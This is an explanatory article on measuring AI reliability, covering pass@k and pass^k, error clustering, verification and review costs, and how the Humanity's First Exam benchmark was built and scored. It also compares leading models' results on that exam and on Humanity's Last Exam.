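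Real steps are seldom independent. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models are more likely to make errors when the record of their own work already contains some. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so it may matter less for current systems. Agents can also do better than the multiplication predicts by noticing and repairing their mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excluded runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, so these figures don't show how often agents recover from mistakes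 overall.

A designer can also correct errors from outside the model. If a model answers each step three times and the majority wins, accuracy per step rises from 98 to 99.88 percent, and the chance of completing 50 steps without error rises from 36 to 94 percent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this much further by splitting the task into tiny steps and accepting an answer to each only when it led the vote by a set margin. The required margin grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps. But voting helps only with errors that vary between attempts, so it can't correct the mistake when a model misreads an instruction the same way every time.

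### Two models with the same average

Two invented models, Even and Patchy, both average 95 percent on a test of 100 easy questions. Even has a 95 percent chance of getting each question right. Patchy always gets the same 90 questions right and has a 50 percent chance on each of the other 10.

| Measure | Even | Patchy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 95% | 95% |
| Pass@4 | almost 100% | 99.4% |
| Pass^4 | 81.5% | 90.6% |
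| Pass^16 | 44.0% | 90.0% |

Multiplying an average accuracy by itself assumes a model like Even. For a given average, variation between questions always raises pass^k and lowers pass@k, because the failures are concentrated on fewer questions. Patchy is the better model for someone who can identify its 10 weak questions and do those by hand, but it is much worse for someone whose work consists of those 10, where it has a 6 percent chance of four right answers in a row.

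Actual models look more like Patchy. In Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, models tried to win Chinese-chess positions that had a forced win. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1 percent of its games. If that rate had held for every position, it would have won at least one of three attempts on 52.7 percent of them and all three on 1.1 percent. The actual figures were 38.7 and 5.9 percent. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on products in use, shows the same pattern. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 averaged 73.8 percent per attempt, which would imply a pass@3 of 98 percent and a pass^3 of 40 percent if the rate were the same on every task. Its actual scores were 87.6 and 58.8 percent. Errors on HFE cluster too. At 98 percent accuracy per answer, evenly spread errors would leave only 72 percent of families with all 16 answers right, but the best model passed 92.4 percent.

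The usual explanation is that some tasks are harder for a given model than others, but the attempts may also influence each other or share a cause. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs published by METR, a group that evaluates AI agents. In 83 percent of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Differences in difficulty could produce much of that gap. But Zhao also warns that runs launched together may depend on the same infrastructure, or on settings that make the model nearly repeat itself. Making all four attempts in one batch may therefore make pass^4 too high. Spreading them over several days would be a simple precaution.

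### When a checker can find the right answer

Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, in contrast to coding, where tests can pick out a good attempt. The choice of measure can decide whether a new version of a model counts as an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on the Thinkingbox tasks. Its average success rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business, but there was no clear difference in pass@5. A user who relied on a single attempt would have noticed the improvement, while one who could run five attempts and recognise a good one would have gained little.

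In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) writes the probability of success with retries as the probability that at least one attempt is right multiplied by the probability that the checker then picks a right one. For formal proofs, the second probability is close to 1, because a proof checker is a program that verifies every logical step and does not accept a wrong proof.

Suppose a mathematician needs a formal proof of a minor result, and a model has a 2 percent chance of producing one on each attempt. In 200 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 98 percent. At 50 cents per attempt, all 200 would cost $100, but the average bill is about $25 because the search stops at the first success. A failed attempt costs only the 50 cents, since the mathematician never has to read it. The mathematician should still check that the formal statement matches the intended result, because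 a valid proof of the wrong statement is no use. The model's pass^4, the probability that four attempts all succeed, is practically zero, but that doesn't matter here because one valid proof is enough.

Retrying doesn't help with problems a model can't solve. If 30 of 100 such results were beyond the model, 200 attempts at each would yield about 69 proofs, and unlimited attempts would add only one more. In a real case that Iyengar gives, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved mathematics problems at an average rate of 27 percent per try. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96 percent of them. The measured success rates implied only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

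Most checkers are also less strict than a proof checker. Suppose 10 percent of a model's programs are correct, and software tests pass all of those but also 5 percent of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 correct and 45 faulty ones pass, so about 69 percent of the accepted programs are correct. Generating another 1,000 doesn't change that percentage. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that when accepting a faulty program was penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even ignoring the compute they required. For weak models it could be zero. The models they tested are old, but the limit comes from the checker and applies to any model that still writes some faulty programs.

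Without a proper checker, a user might take the most common answer or ask other models to judge. Neither is a good substitute on hard problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found many problems that a model solved only rarely, so a majority vote would tend to discard the correct solutions. In Iyengar's analysis of one set of mathematics problems, at least one attempt was right 98 percent of the time, but the majority was right only about 43 percent. On another set, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

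### When nobody checks

Suppose a company receives 10,000 receipts a month. A model reads the total on each one with 99 percent accuracy, and software enters it in the accounts unchecked. About 100 entries a month will be wrong. If each costs $20 to find and correct, the errors cost $2,000 a month.

Pass@1 is enough for that calculation, because the expected number of errors depends only on the average. Consistency matters when several answers must all be right. Suppose the receipts arrive in 500 expense claims of 20 each. If the errors fall at random, 82 percent of the claims will be entirely correct, and about 91 employees will get the wrong amount. If the 100 errors all come from one restaurant whose receipts appear in 10 claims, only 10 employees will get the wrong amount. The same 10 will probably be affected again next month, but the company can prevent that by sending that restaurant's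 receipts to a person.

Having people check every receipt is worthwhile only if errors cost enough. At 30 seconds a receipt and $30 an hour, full review costs $2,500 a month. If it catches 90 percent of the errors, it saves $1,800, so the company loses money. If each error costs $100 instead, for example because it leads to a tax penalty, review saves $9,000. Review breaks even when an error costs about $28.

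A cheaper plan is to have the model read each receipt twice and send only the disagreements to a person. If the errors are random, the two readings will differ on about 198 receipts and both will be wrong on about one, so almost every error reaches a reviewer for roughly $50 of labour. But suppose half of the original 100 errors are on receipts with a handwritten tip, which the model misreads the same way every time. The two readings will agree on all 50, and those errors will enter the accounts without review. The company would have to compare a sample of repeated readings with the actual receipts to find out which kind of error it has before relying on agreement as a check.

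### What a perfect score on a small test would mean

If a future model passed all 136 of HFE's families, the usual formula would give a margin of error of zero. But as Milletarì and Kundu point out, a perfect record doesn't establish that the true success rate is 100 percent. A model that fails one family in 200 would still have about an even chance of passing all 136.

A more useful figure is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a perfect result. If a model's true chance of failing a family is f, its chance of passing 136 in a row is (1 − f)¹³⁶. That chance drops to 5 percent when f is about 2.2 percent, so 2.2 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the family failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of families gives nearly the same bound, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 families without a failure.

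The 16 answers in each family share a task, so a model that gets one right is likely to get the others right too. The test's 2,176 answers therefore aren't independent trials and don't justify a bound of 0.14 percent. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks made the margin of error about a third of its proper size. Extra attempts give a more precise measure of performance on the tasks in the test but no information about other tasks.

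A failed family may contain from 1 to 16 wrong answers, so a family failure rate of 2.2 percent could mean an error rate per answer of about 0.14 to 2.2 percent. If the company's 10,000 monthly receipts were like HFE's tasks, that would mean between 14 and 220 errors a month. The receipts probably differ from those tasks, and the calculation also assumes that the tested tasks are a random sample of the work, whereas HFE's designers picked their questions deliberately, partly because models had failed them. The company would learn more by testing a random sample of its own receipts, although even if a model read 300 of them without a mistake, its error rate could still be 1 percent, or 100 wrong entries a month.

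## How the questions in Humanity's First Exam were made and chosen

To create Humanity's First Exam (HFE), Kelly and colleagues at DeepMind collected widely shared posts from X and Reddit in which users showed newly released models getting something simple wrong. They sorted the errors into five broad areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, obeying constraints, and questions with a false premise (an invented example is "Why did Napoleon fly to Moscow?"). They left out requests to draw pictures so that every answer would be text that a grader could mark objectively.

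This is a good way to find mistakes that annoy people, but it gives a skewed picture of the mistakes models make. A post spreads when the error is funny and obvious. If a model omits a condition from its summary of a lease, the tenant may lose money, but probably nobody will notice in time to post about it.

The researchers then collected 500 pilot prompts from social media, public lists of AI failures and elementary reasoning exams. The five areas turned out to be too broad, because one prompt often called for several skills. A model that gives the wrong total for a photographed bill, for example, may have misread a digit or added badly. So the researchers labelled the pilot prompts in finer detail and grouped them into 23 narrow skills. One skill, "constraint satisfaction", means following strict instructions about format or what to leave out, when they go against what the model would naturally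 write. Another, "algorithmic and symbolic execution", means applying a rule to symbols while ignoring what they mean.

### What a seed question had to pass

The researchers wrote new questions for the exam itself because the old ones might have appeared in models' training data. Each candidate seed question had to test only one of the 23 skills, so that a wrong answer would point to a weakness in that skill.

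The researchers also tested each seed on five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In May and June 2026, they put each question to each model four times and dropped any question that all five models got right every time, because it was already saturated.

Finally, a seed needed a "yes" on each of three review tags, the "Virality criteria":

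- Simplicity: someone can easily explain both the task and what the model got wrong.
- Relatability: people can easily solve it with common sense or their eyes, without special knowledge.
- Shock Value: a leading model's failure looks absurd next to what the model can do elsewhere.

The question about steaming coffee mugs fits all three tags. The hummingbird question from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) would fail on Relatability. A question about whether a faded shirt in a photo is grey or pale blue might fit the first two tags, but a wrong answer would hardly shock anyone.

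Shock Value makes sense for a test meant to draw attention to a problem, but it favours silly errors over expensive ones. For example, a model that reads a smudged 3 as an 8 in an account number could send a payment to a stranger. A reviewer might well reject a question that tests for this, because people make the same mistake.

The process produced 321 seeds, of which 136 (42 percent) ended up in the exam. The exam left out three of the 23 skills, including structural analogies ("A is to B as C is to D"). Seeds for all 23 skills had passed the panel and the tags, so the analogies must have been removed later, perhaps because people can often defend more than one answer to an analogy.

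The number of families varies widely among the remaining 20 skills. Constraint satisfaction has 13, symbolic execution 8, commonsense and physical reasoning 4, general arithmetic 3, and causal reasoning 2. Because causal reasoning has only two families, failing one lowers a model's score on that skill from 100 to 50 percent, so the exam gives little information about it.

According to Rojas's earlier article, 79 of HFE's 136 families (316 prompts) involve an image, the other 57 (228 prompts) are text only, and general arithmetic supplies about 2 percent of all families. Rojas's suggestion that readers picture grade-school arithmetic, reading comprehension and logic puzzles is therefore misleading. Questions with images make up 58 percent of HFE, compared with about 14 percent of HLE, so a model's total score depends heavily on how well it interprets pictures.

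### A family of four

Faisal explains that each seed has three variants, which change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. The neon-sign question, about the colour of the third letter of each word, belongs to a public family of questions about identifying colours.

One could make variants of the kind Faisal describes by asking "Going word by word, what colour is letter number three?", showing a sign with other words and colours, or stacking the words in a column. A model that had memorised "green; yellow; white; blue; blue" would fail on the new sign, and one that could follow the words in order only from left to right would fail on the column.

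The neon question also shows how hard it is to test one skill at a time. DeepMind files it under colour identification, but a model that names a wrong colour may have misread a word, counted to the wrong letter or lost its place in the list. A person can easily do all of these tasks, but a developer can't tell from the wrong answer which one the model needs to improve at.

The question also requires five correct colours, while the mugs question requires one number. If all four prompts in a family ask for five colours, a model must name 80 colours correctly across 16 answers. Suppose it gets each colour right 99.5 percent of the time and makes errors at random. Each answer then has a 97.5 percent chance of being correct, but the chance that all 16 are correct is only 67 percent. A family with long answers can therefore be harder to pass than one with short answers, even if the model is equally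 good at both skills.

### How people did on the questions

Faisal also reports that, for every seed in the finished exam, at least three of four human raters working independently answered correctly. On average, the raters got 90.8 percent right on a single attempt.

The raters' average score is lower than one might expect for questions that are supposed to be easy. If it covers the 136 final seeds with four answers each, the raters gave 494 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. No seed could have more than one wrong answer, so 50 of the 136 seeds, more than a third, would have had one. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that "a majority of humans can complete", which fits this result better than the idea that anybody would get them right.

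Even 90.8 percent may slightly overstate human accuracy, because DeepMind used human success to choose the questions. A question that 70 percent of people get right has a 65 percent chance of getting at least three correct answers from four raters. When it does, the raters' average on it will be about 84 percent, above the true 70. A new group of raters would probably do slightly worse on the exam than the group that helped to select its questions.

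The leading models score 96 to 98 percent on a single attempt, which is better than the raters did. The comparison is rough, since the models' average includes the variants, while the human check that Faisal describes was on the seeds. But it weakens the suggestion that these models can't do what any person can.

No human score exists for HFE's main measure. Someone who was right 90.8 percent of the time, with random errors, would have about a 21 percent chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. Real people would remember their earlier answers, so asking them four times would test something else. The case for requiring 16 out of 16 from a model has to rest on what its users need, and people expect a tool such as a calculator to be more reliable than a person.

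The human check gives some protection against wrong official answers. If DeepMind had written down the wrong number of mugs, every model that counted correctly would have been marked wrong, and the question would have passed the panel. It would then have stayed in the exam only if three of four raters had made the same mistake. HLE had a weaker safeguard, because its reviewers did not have to verify long solutions in full. But a chemistry question may take a day to check properly, compared with seconds for a mug question.

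A mistake in a variant would be more serious for HFE, since it could make every model lose credit for the whole family. But the best model earned 92.4 percent of the available credit, so at most 10 families can have a plainly wrong official answer.

### Six attempts and a private set

According to Faisal, DeepMind took six answers to each prompt, which makes 3,264 answers per model. The score therefore estimates how often a model would meet the rule of 16 correct answers, instead of measuring it by running the exam four times. In the counting formula for pass^k, n is six and k is four.

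If a model answers three prompts in a family correctly all six times and the fourth prompt five times, the fourth prompt has a pass^4 of one third. With partial credit, the family would earn a third of a point instead of zero. The published scores suggest partial credit, because the top score of 92.4 percent corresponds to about 125.7 of the 136 families, and marking each family as passed or failed would give a whole number.

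Six attempts can still miss an occasional error. A model that gets a prompt wrong one time in 20 has a 74 percent chance of answering it correctly six times in a row.

To find the margin of error, DeepMind draws 136 families at random from the exam, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this 10,000 times and measures how much the scores vary. Drawing whole families is the right choice because four similar prompts give less information than four unrelated ones. For a score near 92 percent, the ordinary formula for a percentage gives a margin of about 4.5 points either way, so a lead of a point or two may depend on which questions happened to be included.

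The models had no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, given before the user's question), no web search and no way to run code. DeepMind published 112 of the prompts, which make up 28 families, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The other 432 are private.

Keeping questions private makes them harder to train on, but also makes mistakes harder to find. FutureHouse could audit HLE's chemistry and biology answers because the questions were public. Outsiders can check only about a fifth of HFE and have to trust DeepMind for the rest.

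The main score covers both public and private questions, so a developer could still raise it by training on the public ones. A model that passes 85 percent of families would gain about 3 points by learning all 28 public families perfectly. A separate score for the private families would show whether that had happened.

### Why the failure rate doesn't carry over to everyday use

HFE and HLE both selected questions that AI models had got wrong, but HLE's rule was far stricter. A short-answer question entered HLE only if the leading models failed it, while a question could enter HFE if any of five models got it wrong once. If the models have a 5 percent chance of error on each of 20 independent attempts, a question has a 64 percent chance of qualifying for HFE. With a 1 percent chance of error, it still has an 18 percent chance.

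This explains how leading models can score above 95 percent on single attempts at questions that DeepMind picked because models had failed them. The questions still aren't a fair sample of easy ones. Suppose that in an invented pool of 1,000 easy questions, models err once in 1,000 attempts on 900 of them and once in 10 attempts on the other 100. The average error rate is about 1.1 percent. HFE's rule would keep about 18 of the first group and 88 of the second, and the average error rate on those 106 questions is 8.3 percent. Selection alone has made the measured error rate more than seven times as high.

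Rojas overlooks this when telling people who use AI for tax calculations or contract clauses that the best model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries. The figure refers to families, each requiring 16 correct answers, and the families come from seeds on which at least one earlier model had made a mistake. The best model probably fails less often on easy questions not selected this way.

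However, Rojas also correctly points out that easy questions cover only a narrow range of what people ask chatbots, and that a high score is weak evidence of how well a model will handle a messy research question or a long coding task. A model may fail more often on those than on HFE. Its failure rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than its rate on HFE.

The makers of an earlier test, ReliabilityBench, asked people how difficult its questions were before giving them to models, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). This kept models' answers from influencing which questions were chosen. The people asked were 189 residents of the United States and Britain. The test has 401 questions, none with images, on subjects such as simple arithmetic, rearranging letters and geography, and each question has 27 versions. If a model fails 2 percent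 of the questions that people rated easy, 2 percent is a reasonable estimate of its failure rate on easy questions of those kinds.

A strong model would get nearly all the questions in a random sample right, so the tester would learn little from most of them. If DeepMind had drawn 136 questions at random from the invented pool above, models would often fail on only about 14 of those questions, compared with about 113 when using its filter. The filter is therefore useful for finding weaknesses or comparing models, but a company that wants to know how often a model will fail on the company's own work needs the random sample.

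The hackathon will probably continue the same kind of selection. If DeepMind adds the winning entries to a later version, scores may fall even though the models haven't changed. Anyone following progress over several years would also need results on a fixed set of old questions.

### Whether the panel favours some companies

The five models that screened the seeds may also have affected the ranking. Two were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A weakness shared by Google's models therefore had eight chances to show up in the screening, while one found only in OpenAI's model had four.

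Suppose each company's models have a different set of 100 questions that they get wrong one time in 10, and they never miss the questions in the other companies' sets. The panel would keep about 57 questions from Google's set, 57 from Anthropic's and 34 from OpenAI's. The exam would then have fewer questions that OpenAI's newer models sometimes get wrong, so those models would rank higher even if all three companies' models were equally reliable.

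OpenAI's models did take the first two places, but the effect is only an inference from the make-up of the panel, and there are reasons to think it is smaller than in the example. Models from different companies fail on many of the same things. Most of the leading models on the exam are also a generation newer than the panel and may have lost some of its weaknesses. The panel had as many models from Google as from Anthropic, so the number from each company can't explain why Google's newest models did better than Anthropic's.

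DeepMind could settle the matter by recording which panel models failed each seed. It could then rank the 18 models again, giving equal weight to the seeds that each company's models failed. If OpenAI kept its lead, the objection would be much weaker.

### One prompt and one answer

Kelly and colleagues limited HFE to single-turn tasks, in which the model receives one prompt and gives one answer. They consider reliability just as important for agents, but wanted the results to reflect the model itself, not its tools or the software that lets it act. They define reliability as consistently correct output, so an outage at the company that runs the model doesn't count against the model.

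The restriction makes comparisons between models cleaner, but it also makes the test less like the products people use. A chatbot with a code tool could enlarge the neon sign before reading it, or use a calculator for a sum. A user who notices a wrong answer can point it out, and the model may correct itself. A product could therefore be more dependable than its underlying model's score suggests.

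HFE may understate how much a mistake matters when a model works as an agent. An agent that miscounts the boxes in a photo of a stockroom may go on to order too many, update the inventory and report that the job is finished. In HFE, the same miscount would be one wrong answer and would not affect the next prompt.

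## What Humanity's First Exam found, and how the same models do on both exams

Kelly and colleagues ran Humanity's First Exam (HFE) on 18 models. Some were their makers' strongest, and others were "fast-tier" models, which are smaller, quicker and usually cheaper. The five best got 96 to 98 percent of the prompts right on a single attempt. On family pass^4, the main score, which requires 16 right answers out of 16, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. (Rojas gives 85.6 percent, but Faisal has the same figure as the technical report.)

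OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first of the 18 models with 92.4 percent, and Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 80.5 percent. The three models ranked between them must have averaged about 85.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7 percent, and the weakest model got 18.6 percent.

That lowest score sounds worse than it is, because a model that got 90 percent of answers right, with its errors falling at random, would pass only about 18.5 percent of the families. The strict rule also widens the gaps between the top five models, which are within about 2 points of each other on single attempts but 12 points apart on the main score. This makes HFE useful for ranking models that an ordinary easy test could hardly separate, but a reader who sees only the main scores may overestimate how much the models differ.

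Some of the differences could also come from the choice of questions. The margin of error is about 4.5 points either way for Astra, 6.7 for Carbon and 7.4 for Fable 5.2. Astra leads Carbon by 11.9 points, more than the 8 or so that chance could easily produce. Carbon's 6.8-point lead over Fable is less secure, because the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. The 8- and 10-point margins assume that the models fail on unrelated families. If they mostly fail on the same ones, chance is less likely to explain a small lead, because an unlucky choice of questions would lower both scores together.

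The most expensive models were not always the most dependable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Sol costs a quarter as much, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol scores 57 on that index of general ability, below Carbon's 60, but it came second on HFE, three places above Carbon. Google's own Gemini 4 Neon also beat Carbon. Anyone with a lot of simple, repetitive work has good reason to try a cheaper model first.

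### What it takes to solve a family "at least once"

Kelly and colleagues compare the main score with family pass@4, on which the five best models all scored 100 percent. The difference between the two scores is the Family Reliability Gap. The gap ranges from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model, so the weakest model must have scored about 98.7 percent on family pass@4.

Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once. That could mean at least one right answer among the family's 16, or at least one right answer to each of the four prompts, which would be closer to how family pass^4 works.

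The choice matters because DeepMind wants to know whether models fail because they lack ability or consistency. If a model needs a right answer to each prompt, a score of 100 percent is strong evidence of ability, because the model has answered every prompt correctly at least once. If one right answer in 16 is enough, a model could count the mugs correctly in one picture, miscount them in the other three every time, and still get full credit, even though it arguably can't do three of the four prompts.

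The published scores fit the looser rule better. DeepMind took six answers to each prompt. Under the stricter rule, a model could score exactly 100 percent only by getting at least three of the six right on every one of the 544 prompts, and all five leaders would have had to do this. That is possible, but models tend to repeat their mistakes, so each would probably have a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. The weakest model's score of 98.7 percent would be even more surprising under the stricter rule. It is therefore safer to take the 100 percent scores as evidence that the leading models can do every kind of task on the exam, but not necessarily every version of it.

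### Where the errors fall

Faisal gives single-attempt scores (pass@1) of 97.8 percent for Astra, 97.3 for Sol and 96.8 for Neon, the top three models. If Astra's errors were random, only about 70 percent of the families would be free of mistakes. The actual figure is 92.4 percent, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families.

Astra's errors are concentrated in a small share of the families. Its error rate of 2.2 percent means an average of 0.35 wrong answers per family of 16, but only 7.6 percent of families contain any, so those families average about 4.6 wrong answers each. If the errors had fallen at random, 30 percent of families would have contained at least one, and those families would have averaged about 1.2 each.

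Astra would average about 4.6 if it always got one of the four prompts wrong and usually got the other three right, or if it made one or two slips on each of the four. A developer could remove many occasional slips by majority vote, but if the model always gets a particular prompt wrong, the developer would have to find out why.

Carbon's errors seem to be spread across more families. As one of the top five, it got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right, but it failed 19.5 percent of the families. The same division gives only 1.6 to 3.3 wrong answers per family where it made a mistake. A person with 136 kinds of easy job, each like one of HFE's families, would find Astra undependable at about 10 and Carbon at about 27, even though the two may make nearly the same number of mistakes overall.

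The concentration of errors also means that Astra's 92.4 percent is too optimistic for a job made up of different tasks. That figure applies to someone who asks for the same kind of thing 16 times. Suppose instead that an assistant built on Astra has 16 different easy things to do for each delivery: read the address, count the boxes, compare two dates and so on. These steps are like prompts from 16 different HFE families. A weakness at counting boxes doesn't make a mistake in comparing dates any more likely, so the errors are spread over more deliveries. If each step is as hard for Astra as an average HFE prompt, the assistant would complete about 70 percent of the deliveries without a mistake.

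So pass@1 is the better guide for varied work, and on that measure Carbon is at most 2 points behind Astra. Carbon would complete between 52 and 72 percent of the deliveries without a mistake. HFE's main score matters most to people who give a model one narrow task over and over, as many companies do.

### How people compare

Astra made errors about a quarter as often as DeepMind's human raters, who averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. DeepMind did not test how consistent the raters were.

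Even so, the raters' accuracy limits how high their main score could have been. The share of families a person passes can't exceed the share of answers they get right, because passing a family requires getting every answer in it right. If the raters were as accurate on the variants as on the seeds, they could have passed at most 90.8 percent of the families, and only if each rater got every family either completely right or completely wrong. Astra's score of 92.4 percent is above that limit.

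The lead is small compared with Astra's margin of error, and the raters' average includes people who were careless or in a hurry. A careful person with plenty of time might well beat Astra. Still, the best AI seems at least as dependable on these questions as the people DeepMind asked.

The other models are harder to compare with people. If people's errors were random, they would pass 21 percent of the families. If their errors were as concentrated as Astra's, with 4.6 wrong answers per failed family, they would pass about 68 percent, a little below Fable 5.2. Their real score could be anywhere in that range or above it.

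One way to find out would be to give people all four prompts of a family once each, mixed in with other questions so that they don't notice the pattern. Researchers could also check whether models miss the same seeds that one rater missed. Kelly and colleagues include comparing model errors with human difficulty among their research questions. If models and people get the same pictures wrong, some of those pictures are probably just hard to make out, and a model's failure on them is less absurd than it looks.

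### Mostly errors of vision

Visual perception errors make up 73 percent of the wrong answers. In 31 percent of all wrong answers, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, as it would if it followed a tangled string from a kite to the wrong child. In another 23 percent it miscounted objects, and in 19 percent it made some other perception error.

Pictures appear in 58 percent of the prompts, but even after adjusting for that, models went wrong at least twice as often on picture prompts as on text prompts. The true ratio could be higher, because a model can also see a picture correctly and then make a mistake in logic.

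The 73 percent may not describe the best models well, because if it pools the answers of all 18 models, it mostly reflects the weak ones. Astra gave about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264, while a model wrong a fifth of the time would have given about 650. A company that plans to use Astra would need Astra's own breakdown.

Kelly and colleagues also found that extra test-time reasoning (more computation spent on a question before answering) helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This makes sense because a model can write out its steps on a text task, then read them back and check them. To count the letter "e" in a sentence, for example, it can write the sentence out one letter at a time and number each "e".

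When a question includes a picture, software first converts the image into numbers, and the model reasons from those. If the conversion loses a faint wisp of steam above one of the mugs, the model may reason for several pages on the mistaken assumption that the mug is cold. This is probably the main reason more reasoning helps less with pictures, though it is an inference from how such models work. One could test it by replacing the photo with a written description of each mug. If the model then answers correctly every time, its errors came from perception rather than counting.

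Reasoning may have raised the visual share of the errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on text and 100 on pictures when it answers without reasoning, and reasoning removes 80 of the text errors but only 30 of the visual ones. The visual share then rises from 50 to 78 percent, although the model has become better at both. The 73 percent may therefore mean that developers have found a good remedy for text errors but not yet for visual ones. It doesn't show that language models have always been much worse with pictures than with text.

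For a user, the breakdown matters more than the total score. People who only type questions would avoid most of the mistakes HFE recorded, but those who want to count stock from photos or find the right valve on a diagram should expect more errors than the total suggests. Paying for a higher reasoning setting may not help them much.

### The same models on both exams

A comparison with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has to rely mainly on rank. In November, Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond, the refined version of the exam, according to Artificial Analysis. Both must have scored about 68 percent or more, because Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 68 percent a month earlier.

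| Model | HFE family pass^4 (no tools) | HFE pass@1 (no tools) | HLE-Diamond rank (no tools) | HLE score (with tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% (1st) | 97.8% | 2nd | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2nd | 97.3% | 3rd or lower | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 96.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% (5th) | 96–98% | 3rd or lower | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% (6th or lower) | – | 1st | 74.2% |

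Reasoning effort may differ between the columns. Rojas notes that the HFE results apply to specific reasoning settings, and Artificial Analysis gives Carbon's overall index score at its top setting.

The two rankings agree in part. Astra is ahead of both Sol and Carbon on each exam, but Fable 5.2 is ahead of all three on HLE-Diamond and behind all three on HFE. Every reversal in the table involves Fable, and the other results are fairly consistent. The table has too few models to show whether those that do well on expert questions are generally dependable on easy ones, but it does show that the best model on one exam can do much worse than its rivals on the other.

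This is a problem for an argument Rojas makes for HFE's narrow focus, that people are unlikely to trust a model with complicated problems if it can't reliably solve simple ones. They may be right not to trust it with some complicated problems, such as those that depend on reading a diagram. But Fable 5.2 failed more of HFE's families than Carbon did and still beat it on expert questions. A chemist who wants help with a difficult reaction mechanism would be wrong to choose between the two models by their HFE scores.

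Rankings can also reverse between tests that both measure the ceiling of a model's ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. Those scores are on a scale that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks. So the subject of the questions may be enough to explain a model's fall from first place on HLE-Diamond to sixth or lower on HFE, without any difference in consistency.

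### Why Claude Fable 5.2 does worse on the easy exam

The most likely cause is that pictures are about four times as common on HFE as on the original HLE. Fable trails Astra on HFE by 18.7 points, or about 25 families. If all 25 were among the 79 families with pictures, the two models would be equally good on text and 32 points apart on pictures. In that case, if pictures made up only 14 percent of HFE, as on HLE, Astra's total lead would shrink to about 4.5 points.

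Some other results fit this explanation. Artificial Analysis is trialling a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, which it uses to judge their promise for robotics. Astra scored 79, Sol 78 and Fable 75. The gaps are small, but the order is the same as on HFE. Fable beat Astra on factual knowledge and on hard physics problems, which probably depend much less on seeing. But Fable isn't weak at everything spatial, since it came second, between Astra and Sol, on a test of building interactive 3D scenes. Separate HFE scores for text and picture families would be much better evidence.

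Pictures could explain why Astra's lead would be smaller on HLE, but not why Fable is ahead there. Fable must also know more or reason better on expert questions.

Tools explain very little of it, because Fable still came first on HLE-Diamond, where none of the models had tools. Its 74.2 percent on HLE is hard to compare with its HFE score because it had tools only on HLE. Tools might do more to change the HFE ranking in practice. If Fable mostly misses small details, a program that enlarges images would help Fable more than Astra.

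Search tools would help either model little on HFE, since no web page lists how many mugs in a particular photo are steaming. They were also supposed to help little on HLE, because Phan and colleagues removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. But that was in early 2025, and a model that can search for hours may now find answers that earlier search tools missed.

Reasoning effort could have affected Fable's HFE score. Rojas warns that the ranking may change as companies adjust how much computation their models spend on each answer. But effort is unlikely to explain most of a 25-family gap, because the errors on HFE are mostly visual, and extra reasoning helps least with those. Effort would be a better explanation if Fable failed mainly on text, so this also depends on the separate scores.

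Fable may also be less consistent. A model whose errors fall at random needs to get about 98.1 percent of single answers right to score 73.7 percent, which is slightly above Astra's 97.8 percent. So Fable could in principle be as accurate as Astra on a single attempt and still finish almost 19 points behind, if its mistakes are scattered over many families instead of concentrated in a few.

If Fable's errors are as concentrated as Astra's, its single-attempt accuracy would be about 92 percent. It would then make more than three times as many mistakes as Astra, so the models would differ in ability and not just in how their errors are spread. Fable's pass@1 would show which explanation is closer to the truth. The spread of Carbon's errors suggests an accuracy in between, perhaps 95 to 97 percent.

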